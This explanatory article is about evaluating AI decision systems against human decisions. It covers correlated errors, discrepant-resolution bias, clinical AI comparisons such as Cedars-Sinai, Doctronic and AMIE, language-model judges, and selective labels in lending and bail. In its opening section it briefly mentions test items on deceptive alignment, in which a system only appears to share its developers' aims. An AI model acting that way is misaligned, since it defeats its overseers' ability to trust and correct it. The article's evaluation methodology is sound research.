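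A reanalysis of 52 image-recognition models confirmed that people's errors on distorted pictures are more like other people's errors than like the models'. In *LAION-C* (2025), error consistency between people and vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Language models also make some of the same errors as people, though they share more errors with each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people, who were right on 62.5% of items, with a model that was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items, but both were wrong on about 22%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. People were right and the model was wrong on a relatively large share of the items about deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears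 to share its developers' aims.

These overlaps make a second model a poor substitute for the second person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

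The pattern has exceptions. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models had a mean kappa of 0.23 with each other, while people had 0.57. Some of the models were small and marked nearly every feature as present, so part of the low agreement may come from models being bad at the task.

The cases that two people decided can also help sort the divergences. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models and three trained coders classified texts from 14 political science papers. The models mostly diverged from people on texts that the people also disagreed about, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models. A divergence on a case where two underwriters also disagreed could easily result from a vague lending policy. A divergence is better evidence about the model when both underwriters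 independently made the opposite decision. In the 82% example, two people who agree are right in 81 of every 82 cases, or 85 of every 90 if they share errors on 5% of all cases. Expert reviewers might sensibly start with cases where two people agree with each other but not with the model.

### When expert labels are poor ground truth

All of this treats some answers as right, but those answers are often only another expert's opinion. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months of 2019 watching managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluate five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies. A tool for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

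The managers looked for an explanation and began to question the labels. Radiologists regularly disagree about the images these tools classify, and the same radiologist can read a child's bone age differently on two occasions. Experts handle this uncertainty partly by using evidence and working habits that the training data didn't include. The labels recorded only the experts' conclusions, so a tool could match them well without being very useful in the clinic.

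The pilots had the same weakness, since the hospital chose its own radiologists to supply most of the reference answers. For bone age, it used the average of two senior doctors' readings. One manager wondered whether the department's standards simply differed from those the developers had used. If so, some of the tools' apparent errors were disagreements between two groups of experts. That can't explain the error involving the scalp, but it could account for many smaller discrepancies. For the chest X-ray tool, managers also relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue. The reference answers in that test therefore depended partly on a decision about what deserved urgent attention.

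The study covers one hospital and tools that are now old. Still, a shadow run that treats the duty doctor's decision as correct uses a weaker standard than any of those pilots did, because that decision comes from one person working under time pressure. Where a later test can settle the question, as a biopsy often can for a suspicious mammogram, its result is a better standard than a second opinion. Bone age has no such test, so the spread between experts limits how precisely anyone can measure the model's accuracy.

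## Judging the divergent cases, and some of the others

A shadow run can produce hundreds of divergences, and few of them will have definitive evidence, such as a biopsy, to settle who was right. Most teams therefore turn to adjudication, in which further experts review a case and score the model's and the human's decisions. Because careful reviews are slow, a team may want to send the experts only the divergences and count how many each side wins. That count can show which side makes fewer mistakes, but not how often either side is wrong.

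### Why experts should also see cases where the two sides agreed

Statisticians have criticised this shortcut since the 1990s in diagnostic testing, where it is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one. It assumes that both are correct where the results agree, and goes by the result of a third test where they disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers not to estimate a test's accuracy this way.

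The agency's guidance illustrates the problem with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The third test in this example is always right.

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests disagree on nine people, and the third test agrees with the new one on eight of them. If a laboratory used the third test to correct the older test's results, the new test would match the corrected results for 219 of 220 people (99.5%) and detect 45 of the 46 people listed there as having the condition (98%). The new test is actually right for 212 people (96.4%) and detects 44 of the 51 who have the condition (86%). The laboratory would miss the seven people for whom both tests gave the same wrong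 answer, six of whom have the condition.

Correcting results in this way can only raise the agreement rate. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. In this example, using a coin flip as the third test would raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

The comparison between the two tests is more accurate. In the earlier formula for the divergence rate, the model alone is wrong in *m* − *b* of cases and the human alone in *h* − *b*. The difference between these is *m* − *h*, the gap between their overall error rates, because the shared errors cancel out. The new test made seven fewer errors than the older one whether we count only the nine disagreements (1 against 8) or all 220 people (8 against 15). But counting only the disagreements makes it look as if the new test makes an eighth as many errors as the older one, when it actually makes about half as many.

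Reviewing only the divergent cases may be enough for a hospital to learn whether the model errs less often than its doctors, provided the reviewers are usually right. It isn't enough to estimate how many patients the model would harm, or to find out whether the model has picked up the doctors' mistakes.

Some test developers still use the shortcut. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after discrepant results were retested, although 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles this better because it investigates the discrepancies without using the findings to recalculate performance.

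The FDA's remedy requires the third test to be the best available way of establishing the truth, and requires the laboratory to apply it to at least some of the cases where the first two tests agreed. Expert reviewers can judge some of those cases too, but their judgment is often not the best available way of establishing the truth. The agency warns that a weaker third test may provide little or no usable information about performance, so it is worth taking care over how the reviewers work.

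### Drawing the sample and scoring the cases

Suppose a log holds 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, including 1,000 divergences, and the team can review 400 decisions. It draws 200 divergences and 200 agreements at random. Reviewers find the model wrong in 80 of the divergences and the human wrong in the other 120. They also find 6 agreements in which both were wrong.

Each reviewed divergence represents 5 cases in the log, and each reviewed agreement represents 45. The model was therefore wrong in about 80 × 5 + 6 × 45 = 670 cases, or 6.7%, and the human in about 870, or 8.7%. Reviewing only divergences would have given rates of 4% and 6%, while reviewing both kinds without applying the weights would have given 21.5% and 31.5%.

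Most of the uncertainty comes from the six shared errors. Six in 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or roughly 120 to 580 cases in the full log. Another 100 reviews would therefore narrow the estimate more if they covered agreements rather than divergences. Reviewers can start with cases that look especially revealing, such as those where two underwriters independently opposed the model, but these cases need their own weights or they will distort the rates.

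Reviewers should not know which decision came from the model. This is easy when the decision is a dose or a yes-or-no answer, because the team can print both decisions in the same form and shuffle the order. It is harder with written plans, because their length and style often reveal who wrote them. Ideally, a reviewer would also see only one decision at a time, because two identical decisions side by side reveal that the model and the human agreed.

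The model's decision and the human's each need a separate score on a fixed scale. A reviewer who has to say which is better will pick one even if both were fine or both were dangerous. With separate scores, the reviewer can find both acceptable, or neither.

At least two people should score every case independently, with a third scoring it when their scores are far apart. The team should keep the scores from before any discussion, since discussion makes reviewers look more consistent than they were. Reviewers should also record why they gave a decision a low score before they learn who made it. "The patient mentioned this only on the phone" and "this drug is wrong for the condition" can lead to the same low score, but only the second reason suggests an error.

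### The Cedars-Sinai study

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, followed much of this procedure and reviewed agreements as well as divergences. They studied a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, that uses software from K Health. A patient answers about 25 questions in a chat. The software then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and the patient sees a doctor by video.

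The doctors could see the suggestions by scrolling down the patient's record, though nobody knows how often they did, so this wasn't a true shadow run.

The researchers started with 1,023 visits in June and July 2024 and kept 461. They counted a visit as concordant only if the AI and the physician matched on every point, including the group of diagnoses, the drug and its dose, the type of lab test, and any referral. Of the 461 visits, 262 (56.8%) were concordant and 199 were divergent. Four physicians with at least ten years' experience reviewed all the divergent visits and a random sample of 85 concordant ones, so each visit in the sample counted as 3.08 visits.

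Two reviewers independently read the patient's answers, the transcript of the video visit and both sets of decisions, which took about 20 minutes per case. They scored each side as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The weighted results, as shares of all 461 visits, were:

| AI's score | Physician optimal | Physician reasonable | Physician inadequate | Physician potentially harmful |
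|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 58.3% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Reasonable | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Inadequate | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%. If reviewers gave identical decisions identical scores, as one would expect, all the differences came from the 199 divergent visits, and the AI scored higher in about 48% of those, the physician in 26%, and they tied in 26%.

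The AI and the physicians received equal scores in 67.9% of visits. Both were optimal in 58.3%, and in the other 9.6% they shared a lower score. The AI's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 of the 461 weighted visits, and in about 8 of those the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. Both were inadequate or worse in 5.4% of visits, compared with about 3% if their failures had been independent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the physicians would not have been a reliable safeguard against the AI's worst advice.

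The AI's lead also varied by symptom. For urinary symptoms, the AI scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, which brought in most of the patients, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. Urinary visits made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net lead. The researchers list failing to order a urine test and culture for a patient with recurrent infections as one example of a physician's lapse, so a single habit may explain much of the result.

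Reviewers' reasons are available for 111 divergent visits in which the scores differed and at least one side was rated inadequate or harmful. The AI did better in 71 of them, most often because the physician had skipped a test, treated without confirming the diagnosis, departed from guidelines or failed to refer the patient for an in-person examination. The physician did better in the other 40, often because the AI had sent the patient to the emergency department needlessly.

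In other visits among the 40, the patient told the doctor something that was missing from the chat, or the doctor could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The reviewers had the transcript of the video visit, so they judged the AI partly on facts it never had. This is a fair way to test whether a chat can replace a consultation. But if the AI's advice was sensible given the patient's answers, these divergences came from different information and were not model errors.

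Experienced doctors strongly disagreed about more than half of the divergent visits, which limits how far their verdicts can be trusted. A third reviewer had to join whenever two reviewers' scores for either side were more than one level apart, for instance when one found a decision optimal and the other inadequate. This happened in 114 of the 199 divergent visits, but in only 2 of the 85 concordant ones. The final scores had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.756, but the reviewers settled on those scores after discussing the disputed cases, so the figure probably overstates how much they agreed independently.

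The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the formats were different. K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the reviewing, although academics at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. Even an honest reviewer who wants the product to succeed may give it the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and there were evidently many of them.

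The sample favoured the AI as well. The software withholds most of its advice when it cannot confidently determine whether a patient needs emergency care, and the researchers excluded those visits. They made up 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five, and involved some of the patients for whom a wrong decision would matter most. The result therefore applies only to common complaints for which the AI's confidence was high enough for it to give advice.

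The effect of showing doctors the advice is harder to determine. The researchers argue that their findings are a conservative estimate of AI's potential to improve care, since many doctors may never have scrolled down to see the advice. Doctors who took good advice would have raised the physicians' scores, and those who took bad advice would have added to the errors they shared with the AI. Nobody followed the patients afterward, so it's unclear whether those with the "optimal" plan recovered faster.

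### The Doctronic study

A second urgent care study seems to favour the AI even more strongly. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic, a system of more than 100 cooperating language-model agents, with licensed clinicians in 500 consecutive online visits. Doctronic interviewed each patient by chat and wrote a medical note, and a clinician then saw the patient by video. A language model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, judged that Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and that their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

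One physician then reviewed 97 visits in which the model had found no match, and preferred Doctronic's note in 35 (36.1%) and the clinician's in 9 (9.3%). In another 36, the two diagnoses were really the same, for example "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis". In the remaining 17, the physician couldn't tell which was better. The abstract by Hayat and colleagues describes the diagnoses in both of these last two groups as equivalent, but the physician didn't find that they were equivalent in the 17.

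Excluding the 36 false alarms, there were 61 real divergences. Doctronic was judged better in 57% of them and the clinician in 15%, while neither was judged better in the remaining 28%. The ratio of AI wins to clinician wins was nearly four to one, compared with nearly two to one at Cedars-Sinai. Doctronic could be a better system, but its review was also considerably weaker.

Only one physician gave the 61 verdicts, so we can't tell how many a colleague would have reversed, and the third-reviewer rate at Cedars-Sinai suggests it could be a lot. The physician also knew which notes were Doctronic's. The researchers write that blinding "proved impractical" because the AI's notes were so uniform that a reader recognised them within a few pairs. However, Doctronic's own account, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025), states that the evaluators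 didn't know which notes came from which source. The researchers all own equity in Doctronic.

The clinicians had received Doctronic's note before each visit. The researchers acknowledge that this could have pulled the clinicians' diagnoses toward the AI's. It probably also made the clinicians' notes shorter, since they had little reason to type the patient's history again. All four clinician notes printed in the paper refer back to the intake. But the reviewing physician assessed completeness, among other things, so clinicians may have lost points for not repeating what the AI had already written.

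In one of the printed cases, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. Doctronic's leading diagnosis was viral pharyngitis, with antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the patient for it. The reviewer considered neither note superior, and the language model rated the treatment plans as compatible. Doctronic's note doesn't mention the daughter, so the divergence could easily come from different information. The compatible rating also suggests that the 99.2% figure depends on a generous idea of compatibility.

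Nobody reviewed the visits in which the diagnoses matched, so the study has the gap the FDA warns about. Hayat and colleagues say they measured agreement, not accuracy.

### Newer comparisons from 2026

Written plans can be disguised, but it takes more effort. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The analysis covers 98 patients who chatted with AMIE and then saw a clinician. Clinicians received the chat and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. The system only logged that plan, so this part of the study was close to a shadow run.

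Before the review, a language model rewrote AMIE's and the clinicians' plans in the same template, and the team cut both lists of diagnoses for each patient to the same length. Researchers checked 270 of these outputs to make sure the meaning hadn't changed. Three physicians then rated each case independently, and the analysis used the middle rating. When asked to guess the source, reviewers were right 59% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 69%, so the disguise was imperfect but far better than none.

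Under these conditions, the ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, and the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. This was the most carefully blinded of the three studies and the only one that found no overall advantage for the AI. That does not show that weaker blinding produced the AI's advantage in the other two, because the systems, patients and rating scales all differed, and 98 patients are too few to rule out a moderate gap.

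Rating practicality and cost separately also revealed what one overall score could have hidden, because a plan with every conceivable test may look safe and thorough to a reviewer who doesn't have to pay for or schedule the tests.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses with the final diagnosis in each patient's chart eight weeks later. AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list included it in 90%. But for 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and in many of these cases it was what the clinician had concluded after receiving AMIE's suggestions. AMIE tended to score higher in this group. These may have been easier cases, but AMIE may also have influenced the answer it was later scored against. The FDA advises against comparing a new test with a standard that uses the new test's result.

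The ratings are also harder to interpret because they cover two versions of AMIE. The system had become slow, so after 50 encounters, halfway through the study, the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some recent comparisons review outputs less carefully. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians and four general language models. One reviewer judged each output and passed uncertain cases to a senior physician. For the language models, one of the four reviewers handled 104 of the 150 cases. The same reviewer judged all four models on any given case, so a strict reviewer would have affected them equally. But Doctorina's results went through a separate round of reviewing, so a gap between Doctorina and the language models could partly reflect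 differences in how strict the reviewers were.

### What the reviewers measure against

Reviewers from the same profession as the decision-makers will share some of its habits. If most doctors in a region prescribe antibiotics too freely, a reviewer trained there may approve an unnecessary prescription and judge the model wrong for withholding it. Most of the physicians who rated AMIE worked at the same medical center as the clinicians they were rating. Adding reviewers of the same kind would make the verdicts more consistent without correcting a shared mistake. A few reviewers from another region, or with different training, would be more useful.

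Written guidelines offer some protection against local habits. The Cedars-Sinai reviewers defined "optimal" as an appropriate diagnosis with treatment that followed guidelines, and they faulted physicians for prescribing antibiotics for viral infections. But K Health had built guideline-based rules into its software, so the reviewers were partly checking whether it followed its own instructions. Physicians can also have good reasons to depart from a guideline. The reviewers tried to allow for this, for example by considering a patient's travel plans when judging a prescription for a borderline sinus infection, but they could see only the reasons that appeared in the records.

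Another option is to treat what happened in the past as the right answer. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* did this with an AI agent and 574 old hospital cases, and its published peer reviews show how much the result can depend on the scoring rule. One task was to prescribe the drugs a patient already took at home. The agent listed every drug, as its instructions required. Some physicians wrote "continue home meds", which is normal in an emergency department, and the scoring counted this as zero matches. The agent's match rate was 94.6% and the physicians' was 5.1%. After a referee objected, the researchers gave full credit for the shorthand.

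Even then, board-certified physicians departed from the historical record in 11.5% of their medication decisions. The referee suggested that either several choices were medically acceptable or the simulation hadn't given the physicians enough information. A shadow run that scores both the model and the humans against old records would raise the same question, and reviewers would have to answer it.

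### Language models as judges

A language model can compare thousands of notes in an afternoon, so many teams will want one to do at least part of the reviewing. But in the Doctronic study, the language model judge made errors even in the simple task of matching diagnoses. It reported 97 mismatches, and in 36 of them the physician found that both notes gave the same diagnosis. Correcting these errors raises the share of matching diagnoses from 81% to about 88%.

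That correction can't catch missed divergences, because nobody checked the roughly 400 visits that the judge had called matches. If 5% of those matches were wrong, there would be about 20 real divergences in addition to the 61 that the physician identified. People checked some randomly chosen pairs of notes while the researchers were developing the judge's prompts, but that is no substitute for checking a sample of the final results.

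A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, both the agent and its judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a referee warned of "style-matching bias". In response, the researchers had a board-certified physician check each kind of judgement the model had made. They report very high agreement and no tendency for the judge's mistakes to favour either the agent or the physicians. The second finding matters more, because errors in 5% of cases would add noise to a comparison if they were random but could decide it if they all helped the same side.

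These results support using a language model for the first sorting, with people checking random samples of both the matches and the mismatches, but not letting it decide alone which of two different decisions was better. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share errors. A judge that shares an error with the model under test would approve it, and these are the errors that reviewers most need to find. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps more with shared style than with shared mistakes.

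Language models are more useful for disguising the source, as in the AMIE study. A model can still distort a plan when rewriting it, but a person can catch that by comparing the original and the rewrite, without knowing which treatment was right.

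## When the human decision hides the outcome: lending and similar cases

For some decisions, a later event provides better evidence than the opinions of expert reviewers. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower was a good risk when the borrower repays or defaults. But this evidence exists only for people who received a loan. If an underwriter refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

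Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" is a recorded outcome, such as repayment or default, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that the human decided one way. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Medicine has an older name for much the same problem, verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so a model's accuracy on those patients can be a poor estimate of its accuracy on all patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from heart tracings, traces the idea to 1983.

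Selective labels may also influence the human decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* points out that lenient mistakes are visible but harsh ones aren't, which may push people towards harshness. If underwriters refuse too many good applicants, a better model's advantage would be mainly in the cases that have no outcomes.

### A thousand loan applications

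Suppose an underwriter decides 1,000 applications while a model runs in shadow mode. Each approves 600, but not the same 600.

| Underwriter | Model | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 500 | 15 |
| Approves | Refuses | 100 | 15 |
| Refuses | Approves | 100 | Unknown |
| Refuses | Refuses | 300 | Unknown |

The underwriter's loans produced 30 defaults, a rate of 5%. The model's loans would have produced 15 + *x*, where *x* is the number of defaults among the 100 applicants whom only the model approved. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 100, the model's default rate lies between 2.5% and 19.2%. It is lower than the underwriter's only if *x* is below 15.

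Of the 200 divergences in the log, the lender can score only the 100 in which the underwriter approved a borrower the model would have refused. These borrowers defaulted at a rate of 15%, five times the rate among borrowers whom both approved, so the model can pick out risky people among those the underwriter accepted. But the model would have replaced these 100 borrowers with 100 others, all of whom the underwriter had turned down, possibly for good reasons. Scoring only the visible divergences would credit the model with avoiding 15 defaults and ignore any defaults on the loans it would have made instead.

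The default rates are easier to compare because the model and the underwriter approve the same number of people. A model that approved only 300 people could easily have a lower default rate than the underwriter just by being stricter. If the approval rates differ, the analyst can move the model's cut-off until they match before comparing defaults.

The applicant's decision can also hide the outcome. A lender sees repayment only if it approves the application and the applicant then accepts the terms (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*). It therefore has no repayment data on approved applicants who take a better offer elsewhere, and they probably differ from those who accept.

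### Reject inference

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades, mostly because they need repayment data to train new scoring models. Their methods for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid are called reject inference.

The simplest method is to assume that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with similar scores. In the example, if the 100 unknown applicants have the same mix of scores as the 500 whom both the model and the underwriter approved, their estimated default rate is 3%. *x* is then 3, and the model's overall default rate is 3%, below the underwriter's 5%.

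This calculation assumes that labels are "missing at random", meaning that, among applicants with the same recorded data, those who were refused would have defaulted as often as those who got loans. The assumption holds if the lender follows one scorecard without exception, because the scorecard uses only recorded data. It fails if an underwriter phones applicants and refuses one whose business is about to lose its main customer. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) that the scorecard doesn't include.

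An analyst who suspects hidden information can assume that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. A method called parcelling does this by sorting these applicants into score bands and raising the assumed default rate in each band. In the example, the model keeps its lead unless refused applicants default at least five times as often as approved applicants with similar scores. The analyst can't determine the right multiple from the log. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) concludes that in this situation the result depends entirely on expert judgement, which can't be tested with the data, and advises using reject inference with care.

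Most studies of reject inference have tested it on approved borrowers, the group where it is least needed. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Customers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had made in the usual way.

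The researchers used several methods to predict how well a new scoring model would do on the random sample, then checked the predictions. The table gives each method's typical error for the AUROC and for the share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept.

| How the method treats refused applicants | Error in AUROC | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
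| Gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble all applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Combines such weights with predicted outcomes ("doubly robust") | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Gives each a probability of default, draws outcomes at random many times, and averages the results | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The method in the last row, which Kozodoi and colleagues call Bayesian evaluation, was by far the most accurate. It needs a starting estimate of each refused applicant's risk, which can come from the lender's existing score. In simulations, it worked better than ignoring the refused applicants even when the researchers severely corrupted those estimates.

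Correcting the training data helped less than correcting the evaluation. The researchers' own method raised the AUROC on the random sample from 0.798 to 0.817, while labelling every refused applicant as bad lowered it to 0.668. The benefit to evaluation is the relevant one for a shadow comparison, which doesn't involve training the model.

However, Monedo's approvals were fully automated. No underwriter could have refused an applicant because of something learned in a phone call, so labels there were probably close to missing at random. A shadow run against human underwriters is a harder case. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated it by having staff override some of the scorecard's decisions using a fact the scorecard lacked. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but remained better than the alternatives they tried.

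They also tested the Heckman model, a method from economics that estimates the approval decision and the outcome together to allow for hidden factors. For training a scorecard, it outperformed their own method only when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions, and it did very badly when there was no hidden information. Before choosing a method, a lender would therefore need to know roughly how much its underwriters rely on unrecorded facts, which it can't learn from the repayment data alone.

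### The bail study and contraction

Much of the current thinking about selective labels comes from a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, then compared its choices with the judges'. Nobody had run the model live, but the comparison has the same form as a shadow run, with "release" in place of "approve".

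Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These outcomes could be observed rather than guessed because the judges were lenient where the model would have been strict.

To estimate the effect of following the model in every case, the researchers also needed outcomes for people whom judges had jailed. In one simulation, following the model cut what the study calls "crime" (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, so it depended on a form of reject inference. Judges see defendants in the courtroom, so those they jailed may well have been riskier than their files suggested. Judges may also have had goals that the model's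 objective left out.

The researchers dealt with the hidden information by using differences between judges, an approach that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. It works only if some people are more lenient than others and they handle comparable cases. In lending, suppose the strict underwriter from the example has a lenient colleague, and the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each. The analyst then proceeds as follows.

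1. Take the lenient underwriter's approvals. There are 800, with 64 defaults, and the lender knows the outcome of every one.
2. Rank these 800 borrowers by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the approval rate matches the strict underwriter's. Here the analyst removes 200 and keeps 600.
4. Count the defaults among the remaining 600 and compare them with the strict underwriter's 30.

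If 21 of the 600 defaulted, the model's default rate is 3.5%, compared with 5% for the strict underwriter. Both started from comparable applicants and made the same number of loans, but the model made better choices about which additional applicants to refuse. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how any refused applicant would have behaved.

When Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to judges, they found that the additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released. This is stronger evidence than the simulation provides that the model could have improved on the judges' choices, because it doesn't depend on jailed defendants resembling released ones.

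Contraction requires the two underwriters to receive comparable applicants. If the lenient one works at a branch with wealthier customers, the difference in applicants will make the model look better than it is. The method also cannot assess the model at any approval rate above the lenient underwriter's. And it needs a lot of data. In the example, even with 1,000 applications per underwriter, the 95% interval for the gap of 1.5 percentage points runs from about −0.8 to 3.8, which does not establish that the model was better.

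Contraction has a subtler limit when the human saw information that the model didn't. The 200 applicants whom the lenient underwriter refused stay refused, even if the model would have approved them. Contraction therefore measures how the model performs after a lenient human has screened the applicants, and that human may have used the extra information to remove the worst cases. The model alone could do considerably worse. A lender can use the result directly if it plans to keep a person as a first filter, but not if it plans to automate the whole decision.

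The lenient underwriter's files can still narrow the range of default rates the model might have if it decided alone. Suppose it would approve 600 of those 1,000 applicants. The lenient underwriter gave loans to 570 of the 600, and 18 of those borrowers defaulted. Only 30 outcomes are missing, so the model would have between 18 and 48 defaults, or 3% to 8%. Leaving sampling error aside, it would do worse than the strict underwriter only if more than 12 of the missing 30 defaulted, a rate above 40%. That could happen if the lenient underwriter refuses only people with obvious problems, but the applicants would have to be much more unusual than those in the original example.

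### Applicants whom everybody refuses

Contraction provides no outcomes for groups that even the most lenient person turns down. Most statistical corrections also fail for these groups, because they need every type of applicant to have some chance of approval, a condition called positivity or overlap. When no one in a group is approved, there are no outcomes to reweight, and a model's prediction for the group is pure extrapolation.

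De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that if experts always refuse a certain kind of case, they are probably right, so the analyst can record the outcome they expected as though it had happened. The analyst trains a second model to predict the human decision, then fills in outcomes only for cases where that model gives almost no chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome.

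They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, which the data showed only for investigated reports. The researchers filled in "not removed" wherever the chance of an investigation was below 5%. This did not change overall accuracy on the real data, probably because very few calls fell below 5%. In a partly artificial version with many more such calls, a model trained only on investigated cases performed poorly, but this was visible only when the test included the filled-in cases.

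The approach is reasonable for catching a model that makes absurd predictions about cases it has never seen. It is a poor test of whether a model is better than the humans, because it counts their unanimous decisions as correct. If every underwriter at a bank avoids lending to recent immigrants, a model that would lend to them will appear wrong each time. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can come from a shared bias and leave that case for later work. A team could use the filled-in labels where the agreement has a separate reason, such as a law that makes certain defendants ineligible for bail, and treat the remaining cases as unknown.

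### Bounds under hidden information

When no assumption seems safe, the analyst can report a range. In the first example, that range is 2.5% to 19.2%, which is too wide to be of much use. Rambachan and colleagues offer a way to narrow it if the analyst states an assumption about how much refused and approved applicants with the same recorded data could differ.

In the example, approved applicants with similar scores defaulted at a rate of 3%. If we assume that the underwriter's private knowledge could add at most 10 percentage points, *x* lies between 3 and 13, and the comparison would favor the model throughout that range. If it could add up to 20 points, *x* lies between 3 and 23, and the comparison would be undecided. The conclusion changes when the assumed maximum reaches 12 points.

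That breakdown point gives the team something specific to debate. Underwriters can't say how many of the 100 applicants would have defaulted, but they can explain what they knew about them. If the log shows that they refused most of the 100 because of a missing document, a gap of 12 points seems implausible. If they refused most of them after a worrying phone call, the gap could be larger. This is another reason to record, during the run, why people made their decisions.

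Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income people than for lower-income people. They then calculated how much hidden information would be needed for the difference to disappear across all applications. A bank could do the same calculation for any claim that its model treats two groups differently, since the groups may also differ in how often underwriters rely on unrecorded facts.

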